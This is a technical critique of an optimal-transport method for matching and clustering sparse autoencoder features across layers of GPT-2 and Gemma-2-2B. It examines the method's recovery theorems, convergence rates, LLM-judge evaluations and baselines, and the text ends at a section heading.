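Cao and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "recovers true matches under finite-sample margin conditions". In the theorem, a true match is the source that the same method would choose with unlimited data, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean the source that plays the same role in the model.

Cao and colleagues assume a true but unknown semantic distance $D^\star(i,j)$, which is small when two features play similar roles. They call it the oracle distance, and their transport distance is meant to approximate it. In the proof of the recovery theorem, however, they use "oracle" for $D(i,j)$, the transport distance with unlimited data. They never show that the source closest under $D$ is also closest under $D^\star$.

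Showing this would require a bound on the difference between $D$ and $D^\star$. If the two, expressed on the same scale, differed by at most $b$ for every source, the computed match would be right in meaning whenever the margin under $D^\star$ exceeded $2(b + e)$. More data reduces $e$ but not $b$, and nobody can measure $b$ directly because $D^\star$ is unknown.

Suppose a target feature fires on sarcastic remarks, most of them about politics, and the reference layer arranges contexts mainly by topic. A source feature that fires on politics could then be closer to the target than one that fires on sarcasm about many subjects, and a larger corpus would only make the wrong match more certain.

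### How much data the guarantee takes

Cao and colleagues list typical rates at which the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample of $n$ points from it shrinks as $n$ grows. The rate depends on the distribution's effective dimension $d$.

| Effective dimension | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2} \log n$ | about 7 times, starting from 500 points |
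| 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| 5 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| 10 | $n^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times |
| 20 | $n^{-1/20}$ | about a million times |

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove these rates as upper bounds for independent, equally weighted samples from distributions without very heavy tails. The logarithmic factor in two dimensions may be slightly too large, since the error is only about $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ for points drawn uniformly from a square.

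The slow rate in high dimensions comes from empty space between sample points. If a $d$-dimensional cube with side 1 is divided into $n$ equal cells, each cell is $n^{-1/d}$ wide. When $n$ points are sampled uniformly from the cube, about 37% of the cells contain none. The uniform distribution's mass in an empty cell has to move to a sample point outside it, typically a distance comparable to the cell's width. With 500 points in ten dimensions, that width is still 0.54.

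In Fournier and Guillin's rate, $d$ is the number of coordinates, which is 768 for GPT-2, and no corpus would be large enough at that rate. But in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) prove that the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which can be much lower. Roughly, a distribution has intrinsic dimension $d$ if halving the diameter of small balls multiplies the number needed to cover nearly all its mass by $2^d$. Cao and colleagues don't estimate this dimension for any feature, so it's unclear which row of the table applies.

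#### Reasons for optimism

Features with a narrow meaning may need less data. Cao and colleagues give a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for distributions with a limited number of possible points. Hidden states seldom repeat exactly, but a feature's contexts could form a few tight clusters. For $m$ clusters and $n$ points, Weed and Bach prove that the average error is at most $12\sqrt{m/n}$, on a scale where no two points are more than 1 apart. This holds until $n$ is so large that the differences within clusters start to matter. Until then, quadrupling the data halves the bound in any dimension. However, the constant 12 is too large for the bound to guarantee real matches. With five clusters and 500 points, for example, the bound is 1.2, but no distance can exceed 1.

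Estimating the distance between two features can also be easier than estimating both distributions. *Convergence of Empirical Optimal Transport in Unbounded Settings* (2023) describes a general result that the simpler of the two distributions determines how fast the estimate converges. The source $k$ in the running example is an extreme case because it has a single point. Its distance from $i$ is a weighted average of the distances from $i$'s contexts to that point, and the error in an average falls as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension.

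The error also depends on the ground cost. According to *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs* (2021), it falls as $n^{-2/d}$ when the cost is smooth, such as squared Euclidean distance. In ten dimensions, halving the error then takes 32 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. Plain Euclidean distance isn't smooth where two points coincide, so this rate doesn't apply to it in general. The paper also shows that Wasserstein distances are easier to estimate between distributions that are far apart, which should help rule out clearly wrong sources.

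Cao and colleagues use the same corpus for both features, which helps match near copies. If two features fire at the same positions with the same relative strength, their computed distance is zero even when the corpus poorly represents each feature's distribution.

#### Uneven weights and related contexts

Feature distributions don't fully meet the assumptions behind these rates, because contexts from the same text are not independent. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average error to some sequences in which the dependence between samples fades as they get farther apart in the sequence, so the dependence may not be a serious problem.

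The weights are also unequal, which reduces the effective number of points, commonly approximated as $1/\sum_t w_t^2$. If 50 of the 500 contexts share half of the weight equally and the other 450 share the rest equally, the distribution is about as informative as 180 equally weighted points.

### More text doesn't add points

For a sample to converge, $n$ has to grow, but the method keeps $K$ fixed at 500. In a remark on their rates, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that $n$ equals $K$ for a distribution built only from the top $K$ contexts unless there is an additional argument about how the top $K$ converge, and they don't give one.

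With $K$ fixed, a larger corpus replaces weaker activations in the top $K$ with stronger ones. For a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, the top 500 are 4% of its active positions in the Gemma corpus but would be 0.04% in a corpus 100 times as large.

This shift can change the match. In the running example, where $K$ is 3, suppose a larger corpus adds two more contexts at 0 that tie with the target's strongest activation, while the sources' distributions stay the same. The target's top three contexts are now all at 0, so its distance to $j$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and its distance to $r$, the source with all its mass at 0, falls from 0.7 to 0. The match is now $r$, although none of the features has changed.

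Cao and colleagues don't specify which distribution the top $K$ contexts are supposed to approach. If it covers every context on which the feature fires, the top 500 will never match it, because they exclude the weaker activations. A better selection of 500 would still leave some error, however much text it was drawn from. Weed and Bach prove a lower bound on the error of roughly $n^{-1/d}$, up to a constant, that applies to any $n$ points, whatever their positions and weights.

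A more natural choice would be a fixed share of the active positions, such as the top 4%. $K$ would then grow with the corpus, the lowest included activation would approach a fixed value, and the usual convergence arguments should apply. However, in ten dimensions, halving the error would take 1,024 times as many contexts, or 512,000 per feature, and the cost matrix for a single pair of features would have 262 billion entries.

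One could also keep both $K$ and the corpus size fixed, and define the true distance as the average over many corpora of that size. This is closest to what the experiments do, but the sample does not grow, so there is no convergence rate. The researcher would have to measure the error by repeating the calculation on fresh text.

### Near-duplicate features

A dictionary may contain several features that are almost the same, and their margins are tiny. Suppose the running example has another source, $j'$, whose distance from $j$ is 0.01. By the triangle inequality, the distances from $i$ to $j$ and to $j'$ differ by at most 0.01. The margin is therefore at most 0.01, and the theorem requires errors below 0.005 instead of 0.22. Reducing the error by that factor of 44 takes about 1,900 times the data in one dimension and more than $10^{16}$ times in ten. (The theorem also takes both dictionaries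 as given, although retraining an SAE can change its features.)

Choosing $j'$ instead of $j$ may do no harm, and a weaker guarantee holds without any margin. Let $\hat\jmath$ be the source with the smallest computed distance. Then

$$D(i,\hat\jmath) \;\le\; \hat D(i,\hat\jmath) + e \;\le\; \hat D(i,j^*) + e \;\le\; D(i,j^*) + 2e,$$

so the chosen source is never more than $2e$ further away than the true match. For following a concept through the layers, this is often enough. It is not enough if small differences matter, for example if one source fires on dates in June and another on dates in July.

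In that case, the researcher could report every source whose computed distance is within $2e$ of the smallest. This set always contains the true match. For example, if the computed distances are 0.40, 0.41 and 0.84 and the errors are at most $e = 0.05$, the set contains the sources at 0.40 and 0.41.

### Margins in real dictionaries

Cao and colleagues suggest accepting matches with large margins and flagging the others as unstable. But they report no margins for real SAE features, and their matching tests score every sampled target. They measure a margin only in a synthetic test of a related theorem about supernodes.

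That test is easy. It draws points on a line from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.6, and assigns the distribution to one of two centres, at −2 and 2. The margin is about 1.98, so a Wasserstein error below 0.99 cannot change which centre is nearest. Even a sample of one point has an average error of only 0.68. The test illustrates the theorem's logic but does not show how often real features meet its condition.

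Some indirect evidence suggests that a few margins are small. In a later experiment, Cao and colleagues reran their method with $K = 500$ on the same target features and got the published match for 86% to 98% of them. They don't explain the remaining 2% to 14%, but small differences between the runs could have changed the match where margins were small.

A direct measurement would be fairly simple. The search already computes the distances to the best and second-best candidates, and repeating it on separate samples of text would show how much these distances vary. The variation would give a rough estimate of $e$, although it would miss any error that is the same in every sample.

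### Features with no counterpart

A large margin doesn't show that a match is good. Suppose the closest source is 100 away from the target, the next is 150 away, and no distance is wrong by more than 10. The theorem guarantees the match because the margin of 50 is more than twice the maximum error. But the target may have no counterpart, and the source at 100 may just be the closest of many unrelated features.

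Many features could lack a true match in another layer, since Balcells and colleagues found that many of GPT-2's features appear or disappear at each layer. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, the human raters could skip a target when none of the proposed matches fitted, but the method itself cannot.

Rejecting bad matches requires a limit on the distance itself, set separately for each layer because raw distances aren't comparable across layers. To set it, a researcher could build the target feature's distribution twice, from two separate samples of text, and compute the distance between the two versions. This shows how far apart two samples of the same feature typically are. A source many times further away is unlikely to be a copy of the target, however large its margin.

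## Does it find better matches in tests, and is transport the reason?

In tests by Cao and colleagues, matching features by transport distance worked much better than matching them by decoder vectors in Gemma-2-2B, but only slightly better in GPT-2. The improvement was about as large when they compared the features' centroids instead of solving a transport problem, so transport is probably not the main reason for it.

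### The matching experiment

Cao and colleagues tested three pairs of layers in each model: two neighbouring layers, a middle layer with the last, and the first layer with the last. For each pair, they drew 100 target features at random from the later layer, and every method had to match the same targets to features in the earlier layer.

Two of the competing methods, Feature Flow and SAE Match, compare decoder vectors. A third, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how much each source feature contributes to the target's activation.

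The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It captioned each feature separately, based on the tokens that activate it, then compared the two captions and labelled the features "similar", "maybe" or "different". Because these labels vary from run to run, Cao and colleagues evaluated every match five times. The table gives the percentage of matches that the judge labelled "similar".

| Model and layers | Transport | Feature Flow | SAE Match | Attribution patching |
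|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 11.6% |

The decoder methods scored even worse, between 4.4% and 6.0%, when they matched the first layer to the last through a chain of neighbouring layers.

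Cao and colleagues also report an average score, with 3 points for "similar", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "different". We can combine it with the percentages to work out how often the judge chose each label. For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the transport matches average 2.32 points, with about 15% "maybe" and 27% "different". Feature Flow's matches average 1.51, with about 10% "maybe" and 69% "different". Transport therefore leads whether or not "maybe" counts as a match.

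Some targets probably have no counterpart in the other layer, and these count as failures for every method. The score of 33.6% therefore probably understates the share of available matches that the method found. If only half of the targets had a counterpart, a perfect score would be 50%.

In GPT-2 the scores fall as the layers get further apart, as one would expect if features change gradually. But in Gemma, matching layer 25 with layer 0 went about as well as matching it with layer 12. There is only one pair of layers for each gap, so it's hard to know whether this is a general property of the model.

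### How much the scores could vary

Cao and colleagues give a 90% interval for each score, such as 58.6% ± 2.0, but these intervals reflect only the variation between the judge's five runs. If the judge gave the same labels every time, the interval would have zero width even with only ten features.

A different draw of 100 targets could change the scores by more than that. For a true share $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points for a score of 58.6%. A 90% interval extends about 8 points (1.645 standard errors) either way.

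Differences between methods are usually more certain than this, because the methods share their targets. Only targets on which one method succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. If transport alone succeeds on a share $b$ of the targets and the other method alone on a share $c$, the difference $b - c$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{100}}.$$

For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the error is largest if transport and Feature Flow never succeed on the same target, which gives $b = 0.586$ and $c = 0.204$. Even then, transport has a clear lead of 38 ± 13 points. Its leads over Feature Flow for the other two Gemma pairs also exceed their largest possible errors.

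The lead of 2 points on GPT-2's layers 5 and 6 amounts to two features out of 100. The error is smallest when $b = 0.02$ and $c = 0$, and even then the lead is 2 ± 2.3 points, so the data are consistent with no difference.

In a rerun on the same 100 targets, the transport method scored 37.6% for Gemma's layers 12 and 25, compared with 33.6% ± 2.9 in the main experiment. The rerun sometimes chose different matches, and the judge evaluated them again. A four-point gap between two methods could arise in the same way.

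### What the judge compares

The judge's captions come from the contexts on which a feature fires most strongly. Transport uses the same information to choose a match, which gives it an advantage over the decoder methods. Balagansky and colleagues describe SAE Match as needing no input data, so it cannot use these contexts. Two features with the same top contexts tend to get similar captions, even if they differ in their weaker activations or their effect on the model's output.

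The comparison is still useful to researchers who interpret features by reading their top contexts, because they want matches that look alike in those contexts. It is weaker evidence that two features play the same role.

It's also unclear how reliable the judge is. The lowest score of any method was 4.4%, so the judge probably labels few unrelated pairs "similar". But it may reject many correct matches, because two captions of the same feature can differ in emphasis. If the judge labelled only 75% of perfect matches "similar", a score of 68.2% would be close to the maximum.

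A simple control would be to split one feature's contexts into two halves, caption each half separately and have the judge compare the captions. This would show how high a score a perfect method could get. Comparing the captions of randomly paired features would show the score expected by chance.

### Replacing features inside the model

A second test doesn't depend on captions. Cao and colleagues replaced target features with their matches, used the target layer's SAE to reconstruct the hidden state, and put the result back into the model. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better, and how much of the variance in the original hidden states the reconstruction explained.

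The differences between methods were tiny. For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the results were:

| Method | Judged "similar" | Cross-entropy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 58.6% | 2.74784 | 0.7196 |
| Feature Flow | 20.4% | 2.74774 | 0.7181 |
| SAE Match | 17.2% | 2.74781 | 0.7188 |
| Attribution patching | 27.2% | 2.74804 | 0.7105 |

Feature Flow had the lowest cross-entropy, although the judge accepted about a third as many of its matches as of transport's. The best and worst values differ by 0.0003, which changes the probability of the correct next token by about 0.03% on average. For layers 12 and 25, every method scored between 2.74809 and 2.74820.

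The differences are larger in GPT-2 but don't consistently favour transport. For layers 5 and 11, SAE Match had the lowest loss, at 3.800, compared with 3.806 for transport and 3.955 for attribution patching. For layers 0 and 11, transport had a loss of 3.828 and Feature Flow 3.855.

Cao and colleagues see these results as evidence that their method matches features with similar functional roles. For Gemma, the test is too insensitive to support this. Matches with very different judge scores work almost equally well as replacements, so a low loss can't show that a match is correct.

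One possible reason is that the replaced features are rarely active. If Cao and colleagues replaced only the 100 sampled targets, most of the active features at a typical token would have stayed the same. Their results table also lacks rows for random matches and for a reconstruction with nothing replaced, so we can't tell how much damage a bad match could have done.

### Centroids do about as well

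To test whether distributions are necessary, Cao and colleagues replaced each one with its centroid in the same reference space. The match is then the source feature whose centroid is closest to the target's. Here is how its scores compare for five of the six layer pairs:

| Model and layers | Feature Flow | Centroid | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 66.2% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 20.0% | 22.4% | 23.2% |
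| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 12.4% | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 20.4% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 10.0% | 39.6% | 33.6% |
| Average | 25.8% | 40.6% | 40.2% |

Using centroids instead of decoder vectors raises the average by about 15 points, and using transport instead of centroids doesn't raise it further. Transport's largest lead over Feature Flow is 38.2 points, on Gemma's layers 12 and 13, and centroids alone provide 34.8 of those points.

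Transport did better in most setups, and Cao and colleagues conclude from this that distributions preserve more meaning than single vectors. But transport's leads over the centroid in the table are 0.8 to 3.4 points, smaller than the difference between the two transport runs on Gemma's layers 12 and 25.

The centroid's 6-point lead on those layers isn't conclusive either. If the two methods had different outcomes on more than about 14 of the 100 targets, a 90% interval for the difference would include zero. Compared with the rerun, the lead is only 2 points.

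The two methods are also not fully independent, because transport chooses only from a shortlist of the 25 sources with the closest centroids. If both methods use the same contexts, the centroid method's match is the first source on that list, and transport can only keep it or choose one of the other 24. The results therefore measure how well transport reorders a shortlist, and searching all sources might give better or worse matches.

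However, the two methods may not use the same contexts. The formula for the centroid baseline sums over all positions where the feature is active, while transport uses only the top 500. If the code follows the formula, the centroid of a common Gemma feature could represent thousands of contexts, and some of the centroid baseline's advantage between distant layers might come from these additional contexts.

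#### Why transport could do worse between distant layers

One possible explanation is that transport penalises source features whose contexts vary a lot. Let $V_i$ be the spread of feature $i$, the weighted average squared distance of its contexts from its centroid. If we draw one context from feature $i$ and another independently from feature $j$, the average squared distance between them is

$$\| \bar z_i - \bar z_j \|_2^2 + V_i + V_j .$$

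A transport plan can give a smaller distance than random pairing by matching contexts that are close together. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the contexts' deviations from their centroids may be nearly perpendicular. All pairings then give nearly the same distance, and the transport distance is close to the square root of this sum.

For example, suppose the target has a spread of 5,000. Source A has a centroid 20 units away and a spread of 6,000, while source B has a centroid 40 units away and a spread of 4,000. A is the closer match by centroid distance. But the transport distance is about $\sqrt{400 + 5{,}000 + 6{,}000} \approx 107$ for A and $\sqrt{1{,}600 + 5{,}000 + 4{,}000} \approx 103$ for B, so B is the closer match by transport distance because its contexts vary less.

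When two features fire on many of the same positions, transport can leave most of the mass in place, and the spread matters much less. So transport should work best between neighbouring layers, where near copies are common. The scores in the table roughly fit this pattern, since transport does better on both neighbouring pairs and worse on two of the three distant pairs. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Cao and colleagues didn't test whether shared positions explain the pattern.

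### How many contexts does a feature need?

Cao and colleagues also tested $K$, the number of contexts per feature, at 1, 16, 256 and 500. With $K = 1$, each feature is a single hidden state.

Cao and colleagues report that matches improved as $K$ rose from 1, then levelled off somewhere between 16 and 256. This held for the neighbouring layers in both models and for all three Gemma pairs, but not for GPT-2's two distant pairs.

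So a few hundred contexts, and sometimes far fewer, are probably enough. This would save a lot of computation, because the cost matrix would shrink from 250,000 entries to about 66,000 for $K = 256$ and 256 for $K = 16$.

The experiment shows that several contexts describe a feature better than its strongest context alone, but this isn't specific to transport, because a centroid also becomes more representative when it averages more contexts. Varying $K$ for both methods would show whether transport makes better use of the additional contexts.

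### How much comes from the shared space?

Unlike decoder matching, the centroid and transport methods use the features' activations on a corpus and place the active contexts in a shared reference space. Cao and colleagues attribute their results to the reference space, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of using activations.

Matching by activations doesn't require a reference space, because both layers process the same tokens. A researcher could correlate two features' activations across the corpus or count how many of their top 500 positions overlap. Balcells and colleagues had already used correlations to match features in GPT-2. If correlation also scored around 55% on Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the reference space would add little there.

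The space should help most when a target has no close copy and its best match fires at different positions, because an overlap count would miss that match. This is probably more common between distant layers, so a correlation baseline would be especially informative there.

Attribution patching also uses activations, but it isn't a good substitute for this baseline because a source feature can strongly influence a target feature with a different meaning. Its scores also favour source features that fire often and strongly.

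#### Why Gemma and GPT-2 might differ

The large gains over decoder matching occur only in Gemma. Several conditions differed between the two models:

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations used | residual stream | outputs of MLP blocks |
| Type of SAE | TopK, trained by Cao and colleagues | JumpReLU, already public |
| Corpus | 128,000 tokens | 1.28 million tokens |

The first difference is a plausible cause, since decoder vectors are less likely to stay similar between MLP outputs than along the residual stream. That would greatly weaken Feature Flow and SAE Match on Gemma without improving transport. The scores for neighbouring layers fit this explanation, because transport does somewhat worse on Gemma than on GPT-2, while Feature Flow does far worse.

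Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs for the residual stream of the same Gemma model. Repeating the experiment with those SAEs would show how much of the gain depends on using MLP outputs. Until someone does this, the GPT-2 results are more relevant to researchers who work with the residual stream. In those results, transport beat Feature Flow by 2 to 5 points.

### Matching features for addition

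The clearest evidence for transport itself comes from a test with simple sums. Cao and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B every prompt of the form "5 + 3 =" with two numbers from 0 to 9, and recorded each feature's activations on the equals sign as a 10-by-10 grid. A feature for "the first number is 5" is active along one row, and a feature for "the second number is 5" along one column.

The grids show the difference between the two features, whereas a short caption might describe both as "addition". The test can therefore detect errors that comparing captions could miss.

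All the features came from the SAE for the MLP output at layer 19. Each target was matched with another feature from the same dictionary, so differences between layers couldn't affect the decoder methods. Another method in the comparison had a language model choose the match from a list of captions.

Ten volunteers ranked the proposed matches for 100 target features without knowing which method produced each one. Cao and colleagues measured how often the volunteers accepted each method's match as valid and how often they considered it the best. The transport matches ranked substantially higher than those of the other matching methods. Cao and colleagues report that transport also did better than the centroid.

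A simplified example shows why it might. Suppose that the hidden states form a flat grid in which the prompt with numbers $p_1$ and $p_2$ lies at the point $(p_1, p_2)$. The target is active equally on all prompts whose first number is 5, so its centroid is (5, 4.5). Now compare it with two other features:

| Candidate | Centroid | Centroid distance | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| second number is 5 | (4.5, 5) | 0.71 | 3.54 |
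| first number is 6 | (6, 4.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The centroid method chooses "second number is 5", because the averages of a row and a column are both near the middle of the grid. Transport chooses "first number is 6", whose contexts form a parallel row only one unit away. Real hidden states won't form such a neat grid, but the same problem can arise whenever features have similar averages but different patterns around them.

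The volunteers judged the matches by their activation patterns, so the test again favours methods based on activations over those based on decoder vectors. Directly correlating two grids might have worked as well as transport, but Cao and colleagues don't include that baseline. It's also unclear whether the result applies to features from different layers or to less regular subjects than addition.

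### Replications

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments yet. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cao and colleagues say they will provide the code once the paper is published.

Other researchers could repeat the Gemma experiments, since the model and its SAEs are public. Using 1,000 targets instead of 100 would reduce the sampling error for a score of 58.6% from about 8 points to 2.6, which might be enough to show whether transport or the centroid is better between distant layers. Adding a correlation baseline would show whether either method needs the reference space.

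## Can the same distance group the features of a circuit?

Cao and colleagues also use transport distances to sort the features of a circuit into groups with similar meanings. In their tests, a judge model recognised members of these groups more reliably than members of groups built with other distances, except on small GPT-2 circuits, where Feature Flow did equally well. The scores were modest, though, especially on Gemma.

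### Feature circuits and supernodes

A feature circuit shows which features contributed to one particular prediction and how they influenced each other. Cao and colleagues build theirs with a method that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. The SAEs split the hidden states of every layer into features.
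2. For each feature, the researcher estimates its indirect effect, which is how much a measure $m$ of the output would change if the feature's activation $a$ took another value $a'$. The measure could be the log-probability of the correct next token.
3. The researcher keeps only the features with large effects. These are the nodes.
4. The researcher estimates the effects of these features on each other and draws the strong ones as edges.

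Measuring every effect directly would take a separate run of the model for each feature. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

If a feature's activation is 4 and the gradient is 0.3, switching the feature off should lower $m$ by about 1.2. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that the resulting graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B has 600 to 5,000 features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that sorting a graph's features by hand into supernodes, such as one for Texas and one for state capitals, takes one to two hours.

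### Grouping by transport distance

The nodes of a circuit come from many layers, so there is no single target layer to provide the reference space. Cao and colleagues join the hidden states of all $L$ layers at a token position into one long vector:

$$z_t = \big(x_t^{(1)}, x_t^{(2)}, \dots, x_t^{(L)}\big).$$

For GPT-2 this vector has 12 × 768 = 9,216 entries. Every feature distribution now lies in the same space, so distances between features in different layers are comparable and obey the triangle inequality.

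The next step is to compute the transport distance between every pair of nodes. A circuit of 50 nodes has 1,225 pairs and one of 200 has 19,900, few enough that no shortlist of centroids is needed. Agglomerative clustering then starts with every node in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until a chosen number remains. Cao and colleagues don't specify how they measure the distance between two groups. Common choices are the average, smallest or largest distance between members of the two groups.

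The layers with the most spread-out hidden states contribute most to the distance between joined vectors. Suppose two contexts are typically 5 apart at an early layer and 50 apart at a late one. Their joined distance is $\sqrt{5^2 + 50^2} = 50.2$. Doubling the early-layer distance would raise the joined distance by just 1.5%, to 51.0. Dividing each layer's vectors by the typical distance at that layer would fix this, because doubling the early-layer distance would then raise the joined distance from 1.41 to 2.24. Cao and colleagues don't mention any such rescaling.

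They describe the clustering as minimising the average distance between members of a supernode, summed over all supernodes. Taken literally, this objective can favour very uneven groups. For example, if there are five natural groups of ten features, with distances of 60 within groups and 100 between them, the natural grouping scores 5 × 60 = 300. Four groups of one feature and a fifth with the other 46 would score less than 100, if a group of one counts as zero. Agglomerative clustering finds the natural groups here because it makes all the merges at distance 60 first.

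The same distance might not group the features of real circuits well. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied Ward's method, a common form of agglomerative clustering, to a different description of circuit features. With 16 clusters, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes was 3.28 times their mean, close to the maximum of about 3.9, which occurs when one cluster holds almost all the features. Transport distances may produce more even clusters, but Cao and colleagues don't report the sizes of their supernodes.

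### Can a judge recognise the groups?

For their test, Cao and colleagues selected 200 passages from the Pile where the model assigned the correct next token a probability above 90%. They built a circuit for each passage and compressed it from 50 nodes to 5 supernodes, or from 200 nodes to 20.

The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, captioned a supernode from three of its features. It was then given three other members mixed with three features from outside the supernode and had to pick out the members. Smaller supernodes used fewer features, and those with only one feature were skipped. Guessing would score about 0.5.

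| Method | Gemma, 50 nodes | GPT-2, 50 nodes | Gemma, 200 nodes | GPT-2, 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.605 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.737 |
| Centroid | 0.564 | 0.670 | 0.624 | 0.710 |
| Feature Flow | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.718 |
| SAE Match | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
| Language model | 0.582 | 0.654 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.503 | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.654 |

The "language model" row is a baseline in which gpt-oss-120b captioned the features and sorted them by caption. Cao and colleagues left it out for the larger circuits, which didn't fit into the model's context window.

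Transport beats the centroid in all four columns, whereas the two were about level in feature matching. The 90% intervals are also more informative here because they reflect variation between circuits as well as between runs of the judge. Assuming the two scores are independent, the difference is 0.041 ± 0.020 for Gemma's small circuits, 0.017 ± 0.010 for its large ones and 0.027 ± 0.014 for GPT-2's large ones. Only the difference for GPT-2's small circuits, 0.018 ± 0.029, could easily be due to chance.

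The comparison is also cleaner because transport isn't limited to a shortlist selected using centroids. One possible reason for transport's advantage is that all nodes of a circuit are active on the same prompt. Their top contexts may therefore overlap more than those of randomly chosen features, and transport can leave the shared mass in place.

Still, a score of 0.605 means that the judge classified about 3.6 of 6 features correctly, against 3 by guessing. Part of the reason may be that the clustering must assign every node to a cluster. Human annotators are more selective, and in the 15 hand-annotated Gemma graphs that Patel and colleagues examined, they had grouped an average of 34 features per graph, out of several hundred. When a judge had to tell which five of ten text samples activated a feature of a given supernode, it was right 81.8% of the time for these human groups and 54.7%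 for random ones. The prompts and the task differ from those of Cao and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a language model can evidently recognise a well-chosen supernode in Gemma. Scoring human supernodes in the transport test would show how much room for improvement is left.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. Researchers often use this prompt to test circuit methods because several manual studies have found these two steps.

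Cao and colleagues built a 50-node circuit for it in Gemma-2-2B. They took the alternative activations $a'$ from a second prompt, about the country containing Paris, so that features common to both prompts would get little weight. They then compressed the circuit to seven supernodes. They interpret the model as first retrieving the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then retrieving material about government and US courts, and finally producing "Austin".

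Birardi and Paulo consider these supernodes similar to those in a manual version on Neuronpedia, which they say has 21 features in five groups. They compared the two by eye, without measuring agreement. They also chose the number of groups themselves, using seven here, ten for a 100-node circuit about a rhyme, and nine for a 40-node circuit about opposites, and they give no rule for the choice.

A feature's distribution comes from a whole corpus, so it is the same in every circuit. But a useful grouping can depend on the prompt. Patel and colleagues suggest that for the Dallas question, features for neighbouring states could share one supernode while Texas keeps its own. A grouping based on transport distances can't adapt to the prompt in this way. However, each distance can be reused once computed, which makes it possible to compare groupings across many circuits.

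Cao and colleagues use such comparisons to look for features that regularly work together. They sorted about 18,000 prompts into 500 types, selected a few types, and compressed the circuit of each prompt in those types. They defined the similarity of two features $u$ and $v$ as $s/(n_u + n_v - s)$, where $s$ is the number of circuits in which they share a supernode, and $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of circuits containing each feature. If $u$ occurs in 40 circuits, $v$ in 30, and they share a supernode in 20, the similarity is 20/50 = 0.4. Clustering by this similarity separated two groups of features in circuits for increasing sequences. One group detects opening brackets, and the other recognises a repeated pattern and includes a feature that fires on "03" after an earlier "02". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the procedure finds a meaningful group.

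### When does a feature stay in its group?

Cao and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for supernodes that resembles the one for matches. It assumes that each supernode has a fixed centre $\xi_k$ in the reference space. A feature with distribution $\mu$ belongs to the centre with the smallest average distance from its contexts:

$$Q_k(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[\rho(z, \xi_k)\big].$$

The margin $\Gamma$ is the difference between the smallest and second-smallest of these averages. If the distribution $\hat\mu$ computed from a finite corpus satisfies

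$$W_\rho(\hat\mu, \mu) < \frac{\Gamma}{2},$$

the feature is assigned to the same centre as with unlimited data.

This is a special case of the matching theorem, with the centres as sources, because $Q_k$ is the transport distance from the feature to a single point at $\xi_k$. The condition is stricter than necessary because the assignment depends only on a few averages, which are easier to estimate than the whole distribution.

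#### The synthetic check

The synthetic test mentioned earlier, with a normal distribution (mean −1, standard deviation 0.6) and centres at −2 and 2, illustrates this theorem. Its margin follows from a formula. For a normal variable $Y$ with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}|Y| = s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-a^2/(2s^2)} + a\,\big[1 - 2\Phi(-a/s)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The difference between a point and the centre at −2 has mean 1, which gives an average distance of 1.024. For the centre at 2 the mean difference is −3, and the average distance is 3.000. The difference is the margin of 1.976.

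As Cao and colleagues enlarged the sample, the Wasserstein error shrank and both average distances approached their true values. But even very small samples usually give the right assignment. A single point is closer to the wrong centre only 4.8% of the time, and a sample of four points is closer to it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. A distribution with mean −0.1 would be a harder test because its margin is only 0.2, and the average error doesn't fall below half of that until the sample has roughly 60 points.

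#### Merging without centres

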